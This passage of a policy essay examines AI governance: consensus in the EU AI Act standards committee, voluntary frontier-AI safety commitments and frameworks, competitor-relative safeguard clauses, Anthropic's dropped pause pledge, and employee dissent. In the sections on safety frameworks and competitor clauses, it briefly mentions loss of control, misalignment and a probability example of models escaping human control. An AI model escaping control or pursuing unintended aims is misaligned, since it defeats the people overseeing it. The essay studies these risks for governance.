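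The mirror committees matter more for votes, and industry has a majority in several of them. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Civil society had 4% of the seats on the French committee and two of the 89 seats on the British one. People who worked for Microsoft regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader can't depart from the agreed national position but may have helped shape it.

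An anonymous expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points. This looked like consensus, but they all turned out to have the same line manager. In Resnick's example from internet standards, a chair can discount a hundred recruits from one company. A JTC 21 chair would find that difficult, because the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids members to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from a meeting.

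The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that standards require technical expertise and that companies are their main users. This is a good reason to have many engineers on the committee, but it is less persuasive for questions such as how much discrimination a system should be allowed to cause. The company selling the system has an obvious interest in the answer, and its engineers have no special expertise on the question.

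### Risk to whom?

The committee's longest known dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. Large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt it for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. One practical reason was that CEN and CENELEC have agreements to give priority to international standards where these meet European requirements. Another was that a company that sells worldwide would rather follow one standard than two.

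The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, mainly because it covers risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company's hiring software rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Fixing it would cost €2 million, while the company expects to lose €500,000 in complaints and lost sales if it doesn't. If the company considers only its own risk, it might reasonably leave the software alone. Under the AI Act, it has to consider the harm to the applicants, most of whom will never find out why they were rejected.

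ISO/IEC 42001 also has a different aim from the AI Act. It deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products, and a well-run organisation can still make a harmful product.

After an argument that held up work on quality management for over a year, JTC 21 compromised by going through the international standard line by line, keeping what fitted the AI Act and departing from the rest. According to an expert who sat on both committees, nobody at the international level had challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

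People worried about fundamental rights won this dispute more because of the law than because of the consensus procedure. Parliament and governments had already decided whose risks counted, and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that ignored their decision. Members who raise a concern that the AI Act doesn't mention have no such backing. People who fear human extinction have little to gain from JTC 21, since the Act leaves the most advanced general-purpose models to a separate Code of Practice.

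### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the standards were badly late. The Commission had wanted them that year and was pressing CEN and CENELEC to solve the committee's problems. Without standards, companies would have to work out for themselves what the law required, which is hardest for small companies without large legal departments.

On 30 September, the Technical Boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC paused new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over and the responsible working group had resolved the comments. At a meeting on 14–16 October, they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures. The package aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

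Under one measure, a small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. The other measure allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the national bodies had supported it in the enquiry. In that case, JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

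| | Usual procedure | October 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who finishes the draft | The whole working group, by consensus | For six drafts, a small group of active experts |
| The working group's role at the end | Agrees on the text | Receives it for information and final comments |
| National votes | One in the enquiry and one on the final text | One, if the enquiry vote is positive |
| Comments from the enquiry | Dealt with before the final vote | If there is no final vote, dealt with in the next version |

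Suppose a draft on bias lets companies choose which groups of people to test their systems on. ANEC, the consumer organisation, notices that a company could leave out the groups its system treats badly, and several national bodies submit that objection. Normally the working group would have to respond, and national bodies that disliked the response could vote against the final text. With the shortcut, if most national bodies vote yes in the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish the draft with the loophole still in it. The objection stays on file for the next version. Companies can rely on the loophole until then, unless the Commission spots the problem and refuses to cite the standard.

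ISO and IEC put off comments in this way only at their last ballot, whereas the October measures allowed it after the first national vote. This could easily become normalising, because objectors would be promised that someone will deal with their comment after the decision it was meant to influence.

The shortcut might also lead some national bodies to vote no when they would once have voted yes and asked for changes, since a no vote may be their only way of getting those changes. Voting no helps bodies that nearly have enough votes to block a draft, but it doesn't help a consumer group that has no vote and can't persuade a national body to take up its objection.

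### Dissenters who wanted consensus back

MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that on 23 October 2025 the people in charge of several of the standards wrote to CEN and CENELEC, asking them to restore consensus-building. They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the two bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC defended the measures the same day as temporary and needed to deliver the standards on time. They said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, which doesn't mean that those organisations agreed.

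Most of the critics discussed so far think consensus suppresses dissent, but the project leaders wanted it as protection against suppression. A working group that needs consensus has to try to resolve a serious objection before it moves on, which gives an objecting member much more leverage than one who may only send "final comments" to a drafting group.

Solomon and other critics of consensus usually compare it with more open alternatives, such as publishing every expert's separate judgement or attaching a minority statement. The October measures instead moved the drafting from a large group that had to reach agreement to a small group that didn't have to convince the large one. Whether consensus suppresses minority concerns therefore depends partly on what would replace it, which in an organisation under deadline pressure may be a decision by fewer people.

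However, the letter is ambiguous evidence of a minority defending itself. Project leaders run the drafting of a standard, so the measures threatened to take away some of their own work. A rule that protects sustained opposition also protects companies that benefit from delay. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately slowing JTC 21 down because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. If so, a small drafting group could have made it harder for these companies to obstruct a strong standard.

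The result depends heavily on who joins such a group. Choosing experts who are "already active" saves time, since they know the drafts, but it also favours organisations that can pay someone to attend every meeting. ANEC had experts in all the working groups, so consumers might have been represented, but ECOS was following the work without taking much part in technical discussions. The hidden-profile experiments suggest another danger, that a small group is more likely than a large one to lack the only person who knows about a particular problem. Letting that person comment at the end is a poor substitute if they have a few days to read a long draft that everyone else already considers settled.

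An estimated five people at most did the writing on one national committee, so a defender of the measures could argue, with some justification, that a few people were writing the standards anyway. But those five still needed the agreement of people who weren't writing, and the measures removed that requirement at the drafting stage.

The objections had some effect. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in November that the chair had prepared an implementation plan to take experts' concerns into account. The newsletter, which JTC 21's inclusiveness task group reviews before publication, doesn't describe what the plan changed. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that at the committee's Copenhagen meeting later that month, the Commission again stressed how urgently it needed the standards.

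### The first cited standard

The first standard cited in the Official Journal was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. It covers Article 17, the part of the law for which the companies had wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's summary of developments in November 2026, reports that the Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Providers of high-risk systems who follow it are now presumed to comply with Article 17.

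The working group had agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards began the meeting at which they adopted the shortcuts. The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. An ordinary working group, chaired by the small-business organisation, had agreed on one of the committee's most disputed subjects without a special drafting group. This supports the project leaders' view that consensus could still work.

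The group took a long time to reach unanimity, though, and the Commission had made it easier by ruling out ISO/IEC 42001, the option that the two sides disagreed about most. The group's unanimity also doesn't mean that the enquiry was equally harmonious. If CEN and CENELEC skipped the Formal Vote, any objections that national bodies raised in the enquiry would be left for the next version.

Quality management was also one of the easier subjects. A standard on it can require a company to assign responsibilities and document its testing without deciding how much discrimination is too much. The standards that come closer to setting that limit were further behind. In November 2025 the groups working on data quality and on bias were still hoping to produce a working draft by December. Another group was going clause by clause through members' requests to reconsider parts of the risk management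 standard, and had finished two clauses and part of a third. This process gives objectors a proper hearing, but its slowness also explains why the Technical Boards lost patience.

### Faster standards, more participants

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the law on standardisation as a whole. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the reform would cut the average time needed to develop a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, and companies could use interim results to help show that they comply with the law before a standard is finished. JTC 21 was not especially slow by comparison, since EN 18286 took roughly three and a half years from the Commission's first request to citation, although the Commission may measure development time from a different starting point.

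The proposal would also strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part, and would add transparency requirements. Its aims of speed and wider participation conflict to some extent. Suppose a committee has 48 meetings over four years instead of 72 over six, and 30 organisations raise objections instead of 20. The number of meetings per objecting organisation falls from 3.6 to 1.6. Better preparation could make up for part of that, but people who need time to learn the procedure would probably lose most, and they are often the newcomers the reform is supposed to help.

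Giving consumer groups and trade unions a larger role in the national bodies could matter more than adding people to JTC 21, because the national bodies vote. If these groups held a quarter of the seats on the mirror committees, instead of the 2% to 4% they have in Britain and France, national bodies would find it much harder to ignore them when deciding their positions. But a duty to let them take part doesn't guarantee them that many seats.

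The reform would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when suitable standards aren't available. These can protect a minority concern if a powerful group deadlocks the committee by refusing any strict requirement. But the Commission can adopt them without a vote of the national standards bodies, so a group that had won its case in the committee could still lose it at the Commission. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might publish guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. Guidance doesn't create a presumption of conformity, but it would help companies somewhat without hurrying the committee. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the reform.

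### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. The complainants wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September, shortly before the dispute over the shortcuts (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025, case 1974/2025/MIK).

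The Commission answered on 12 February 2026. It accepted that a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice required it to monitor the work closely, but rejected most of the demands. It argued that CEN and CENELEC were private organisations with their own rules and that publishing working documents would harm their commercial interests. In 2024 the Court had ruled that the public must have free access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission replied that this ruling didn't cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it.

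The Commission also said it did not hold the agendas, the minutes or any documents showing who employed the experts. Its answer about the minutes is narrow, because CEN and CENELEC upload them to their online platform after each meeting, and several Commission officials can log in and open the committee's folders.

The Commission had a stronger argument against applying its rules for official expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. But the complainants had also asked for interests to be disclosed, and the argument does not apply to disclosure, because a consultant could name a client and stay on the committee.

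Confidentiality has some benefits for minorities. A company engineer may more readily admit that a competitor's critic has a point if the remark won't appear in the press, and someone who opposes an employer's position may need anonymity. Naming organisations without attributing individual remarks would preserve most of these benefits, as would publishing each objection to a draft with the working group's answer but without names. CEN and CENELEC could also publish the results of the membership questionnaire without identifying anyone.

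In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter dated 30 April 2026, Anjinho credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitored the committee and tried to make it inclusive. But she noted that the Court had not decided whether there might also be an overriding public interest in seeing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations.

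On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the organisations that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests don't bind the Commission, but it risks public criticism if it ignores them. A list of members' affiliations would largely settle the argument over who sits on JTC 21. To find out whether the objectors lost on the merits, the public would also need to see their objections and the working groups' replies.

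## Whether company commitments settle at the weakest acceptable terms

Many safety rules for the most capable AI models began as promises that companies made alongside their rivals. A company can refuse to sign a voluntary commitment without breaking any law, so a drafter who wants every signature has to satisfy the least willing company. If that company's limit sets the terms, the drafter will drop any safety measure the company considers too burdensome, even if all the others would have accepted it.

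### Five companies and one text

Suppose five companies of equal size will accept safety rules up to strictness levels of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. A text that all five must sign can be no stricter than 2. The three with the highest limits could agree on 5, but that would leave out the other two. Assume for now that signatories do exactly what the text requires and that other companies take no precautions.

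| | All five sign at 2 | Three sign at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average strictness | 2 | 3 |
| Strictness of the least careful company | 2 | 0 |

The coalition of three is safer for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, because these depend mostly on how careful companies are on average. The weak text that everyone signs is safer when one failure could hurt everyone, or when a terrorist can pick the model with the weakest safeguards, because these dangers depend mostly on the least careful company.

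The coalition's advantage also depends on its share of users. If the two outsiders serve a share x of all users, average strictness is 5(1 − x), which is above 2 only while x is below 60%. Users who dislike restrictions may switch to the outsiders, which would raise x.

The result changes if the companies behave differently. If each company would have adopted the strictest terms it could accept even without an agreement, average strictness would have been 5.4. An agreement at 2 does not lower that average if the companies treat it as a minimum, but it cuts the average by more than half if they all decide that 2 is enough. A law that held companies outside the coalition to 3 would make the coalition safer on both measures.

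Negotiators can also avoid the choice by writing a demanding rule and letting each company decide what it means. All five companies could promise to keep risks "acceptable" and stay at their current levels of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The promise would sound much stricter than a rule set at 2, but no one could tell whether it was without checking what the companies do.

### Eight promises to the White House

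In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

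The companies decided for themselves what was enough, and nobody was assigned to monitor whether they kept their commitments. They agreed, for example, to "empower" their trust and safety teams without defining the term. The July text covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, so it didn't apply to a company's later models if they never passed that mark. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

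Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30, and Apple lowest, with 4. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

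Companies did well on commitments that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The study's summary gives an average of 17% for this commitment, while its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure is probably closer, because the average can't exceed 20.8% if none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds.

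These scores measure openness as much as conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose it gets a zero, even though only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

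Still, the scores run from 13% to 83%, whereas they should be low and close together if the common text had pulled every company down to the level of the least willing one. The commitments apparently didn't hold back the more open companies, and they didn't do much to raise the others. That is roughly what the example predicts for a vague promise.

### The promise to stop

Ten months later, 16 companies signed a more demanding text at the AI summit in Seoul. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. These companies operated under a wide range of governments, including those of China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

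Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text, contains no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

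On paper, this is much stricter than one would expect the least willing of 16 companies to accept. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments only "as appropriate", so the strictness of its promise to stop depends on where it sets them. Companies may also withhold commercially sensitive details, and may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

Developers had reportedly been slow to carry out an earlier commitment. At Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the British government's testers pre-release access by late April 2024.

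In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025. Ten of them were among the 16 original signatories of the Seoul promise. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not on the list.

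| Element | Policies with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when a model is released | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

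Elements that could stop a product are less common than elements that describe how the company will look after it. All 16 original signatories agreed to the same text, but 19 months later, by METR's classification, only six had turned its strictest terms into policy by setting thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development. The six were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

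The policies also differ in which dangers they cover. Most include biological weapons and cyberattacks. Naver and xAI list loss of control, and Google DeepMind lists misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Only Cohere's and Nvidia's policies cover discrimination.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, argues in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety frameworks are especially valuable where a new model adds danger beyond what existing tools allow and the damage to public safety could be severe. This selectivity makes sense for planning against catastrophes, but it means that someone worried about biased hiring software will find little in these policies and has to hope that the companies deal with the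 problem elsewhere.

### Policies that did not exist before

The best evidence against the pessimists is that most of these documents appeared after the companies had promised to write them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement. The UK government said in a press release on the summit that the other companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

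Three large companies acted in the month of the deadline, which was probably not a coincidence. They may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which was about to impose duties on their models, and the deadline's effect is hard to separate from the regulation's. By METR's count, six original signatories had still published nothing, which shows that the deadline alone did not compel companies to publish.

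Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some of the voluntary policies then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They still choose the thresholds, so the law may do more to enforce a company's promise than to make it stricter. Even so, a weak text that everyone signs can lead to something stronger, and the calculation with five companies leaves that out.

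### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

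The companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't break into computer systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work. An independent board committee will oversee the process and make sure any problems are fixed.

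*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards, so the Accord's content is still largely undecided. The Accord is too recent for a compliance study like the one on the 2023 commitments.

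The four layers are weaker than the Seoul text because they include no thresholds and no promise to stop. They also include no commitment on the pace of development, although Amodei had called for coordination on pace less than three weeks earlier. But the Accord is stricter about verification, so the three texts do not show a steady decline. In Seoul the companies agreed only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders were involved in assessing their models, while under the Accord each of them has accepted an outside auditor.

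In theory, the least willing of six signatories should be easier to satisfy than the least willing of 16, but the six included companies as different as Anthropic and xAI. A small group also disadvantages the companies outside it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August on a White House meeting with the biggest AI companies and on smaller laboratories' complaints that they couldn't see the rules. A laboratory that has no part in writing the large companies' standards may later find that customers or regulators expect it to follow them.

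### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A company can also end up with weak terms without signing anything if its own policy lets it relax when a rival is careless. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identifies provisions that seem to allow this, some explicit and some only implied, at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI added the clearest of these provisions in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

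Meta's version is less direct. Under its framework, a model counts as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so Meta's model could apparently stay below the threshold if a rival's were equally dangerous. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still allows for lower security if comparable models are less well protected.

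Suppose all five companies in the earlier example had a clause like OpenAI's, and the company at 2 released a dangerous model. The other four could each drop to just above 2. The least careful company would then have set the standard for the industry without negotiating.

The companies' argument for these clauses is reasonable in some cases. If a terrorist can already get the same instructions from a freely available model, another company that refuses to provide them loses customers without preventing anything. According to Williams and colleagues, this is true only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together.

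The argument fails more often for other harms. Bad health advice, for example, does more damage the more people receive it. If each careless model carries a separate 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2% with two models and 4.9% with five. Each company could truthfully say it had added only about one percentage point.

A company would also need to know how dangerous its rival's model is and what safeguards it has, some of which may be secret. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 with extra protections because it had not yet determined whether the model had passed one of the company's own thresholds. A developer that can be this unsure about its own model will rarely be sure about a rival's. Williams and colleagues add that no aviation regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more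 passengers. One of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the EU's code for such models, so they have some stake in these rules. But the Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote the clauses, has also warned of "risk creep".

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptable. From the beginning, the policy made an exception in case rivals were careless. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", but in October 2024 Anthropic widened it to any case in which a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to stop.

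The company's main reason was the problem in the coordination game described earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" while responsible ones lost the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Anthropic also blamed politics, saying in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level.

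Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict rule can therefore hide a danger if people avoid triggering the rule.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments", and report on its models' risks every three to six months. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show its own models are safe, in which case Anthropic will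 match them.

That leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In the coordination game, a developer needed to be about 67% confident that its rival would pause, but Anthropic asks for strong evidence about all of its rivals. If every developer adopted the second promise, each could wait for the others to prove their models safe before the promise bound it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and lower them if others were lax, and now begins with weaker ones and raises them if others are strict or if it has a clear lead.

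They are particularly concerned that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Dropping it also removes a possible warning to others, because a pause would have shown governments that a leading company thought the danger was serious. Publishing a report that the risks are too high while releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker pledge and skip the reports, and they note that Anthropic still mostly grades its own work. In Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR likes the risk reports but fears "frog-boiling", a series of small concessions that nobody notices until they add up.

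Williams and Freund nevertheless came to a more favourable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than one the company would have escaped by arguing that its contribution to the risk was small. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. Their case for the company's candour is persuasive, but accepting it means admitting that the original pledge was worth less than many people believed.

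The new policy does make some room for recorded dissent. When Anthropic heavily redacts a report on a highly capable model, an outside reviewer must examine it, and the reviewer's published findings may include disagreements with the company. The condition is narrow, and lightly redacted reports don't need such a review.

Nobody negotiated this change with Anthropic, so the search for consensus can't have caused it. Competition produced the result that critics expect from consensus. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed, were stricter on this point than its new policy. They didn't hold the company to the pledge because signatories can change their approach if they explain the change, and nobody enforces the commitments.

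### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that decline to sign the Code must still obey the Act. The Code therefore more closely resembles the coalition of three in a country where the law restrains the outsiders.

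Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and more than 1,000 people and organisations took part. The list of risks that every signatory must assess shrank during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the first three and harmful manipulation were mandatory. Discrimination had moved to a second list of risks for companies to consider. Under the final Code, published in July 2025, the same four remained mandatory, and companies also had to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

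The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process in March 2025 because it thought the draft neglected threats to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act warned the Commission against making assessments of such risks optional. That July, 43 organisations and nine academics and other experts signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which mentions long-standing criticism that industry had heavily influenced the Code.

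There is a legal argument for the shorter list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a fairly simple program can discriminate. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could legally have kept discrimination on the mandatory list. Loss of control stayed on it, so a text can be weak on one minority's concern and fairly strong on another's.

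Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed lobbying in an April 2025 report. They claimed that large technology companies had "structural advantages", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* summarises their claims that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting, while civil society groups could often respond only with emojis on an online platform. Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman about a conflict of interest involving the Commission's AI Office.

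The Commission's drafting plan included separate workshops with model developers because the Code was mainly addressed to them. As with the standards committee, this justifies consulting engineers about tests but not giving their employers more say over which harms count. However, the developers' access doesn't prove that they influenced the Code. The US government wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code, which suggests that American companies hadn't got everything they wanted.

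The mandatory list was also close to what some companies were already doing. Google DeepMind's policy covers much the same four dangers. The Code required more of Meta, whose own framework left out loss of control and manipulation. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole Code.

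So the drafters set stricter terms than the least willing company would accept. They could proceed without Meta because the AI Act applies to it anyway, and Meta would have to show regulators that it complies in some other way. The Code still leaves a good deal to its signatories' discretion. Each must divide every systemic risk it identifies into measurable levels, including at least one its model has not reached, but it chooses the levels itself.

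### What competition law allows

Even if every leading developer wanted to slow down, their lawyers might advise them not to agree on it. American and European competition law both restrict agreements between rivals that limit what they produce, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like such an agreement. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition itself was dangerous because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

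Competition law can also protect the public from agreements between companies to settle for weak terms. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an arrangement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The carmakers had coordinated tank sizes for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had assured each other that none of them would clean much better than the law required. AI companies could do similar damage by agreeing that testing beyond a certain point was unnecessary, and they might well describe that agreement as a safety standard.

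Under the law, companies can generally do safety research together, exchange test results and agree on technical standards that don't shut out competitors. Meetings under the White House Accord are probably safe if they deal with audits and riskier if they turn to release dates. The president's signature doesn't by itself protect the companies. Any company can pause development on its own. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is its own policy, though a regulator might question whether announcing it amounts to an invitation to collude.

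Governments can remove most of the difficulty that competition law creates. A law that makes every developer pause is not an agreement between rivals. The US Defense Production Act also already lets the government sponsor some voluntary agreements and gives their members a defence against competition claims. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A company that says competition law prevents it from slowing down could make that claim more convincing by publishing such a request and the department's answer.

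## Whether dissenting AI company employees were heard

Executives negotiate company commitments, but their employees are often the first to see a worrying test result. Some employees may say nothing about it because their employer could punish criticism through a contract, the loss of shares or a damaged career. Others may stay silent because of consensus rather than fear of punishment, deferring to colleagues and assuming that a worry nobody else mentions must be exaggerated.

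Financial interest and reluctance to speak before colleagues do can reinforce each other. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, suppose ten employees all privately want their company to slow down. The first will say so publicly even if nobody else does, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the first employee has valuable shares to lose and so waits for one colleague to speak, nobody speaks, even though everyone's opinion of the danger has not changed.

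An employer may therefore need to silence only the boldest person to keep the others quiet. A joint letter can help employees speak up if its organisers keep the names secret until enough people have signed, because then nobody has to go first. But this would work just as well if all the signatories were mistaken.

### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat of losing it could still have kept people quiet. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. In July,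 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

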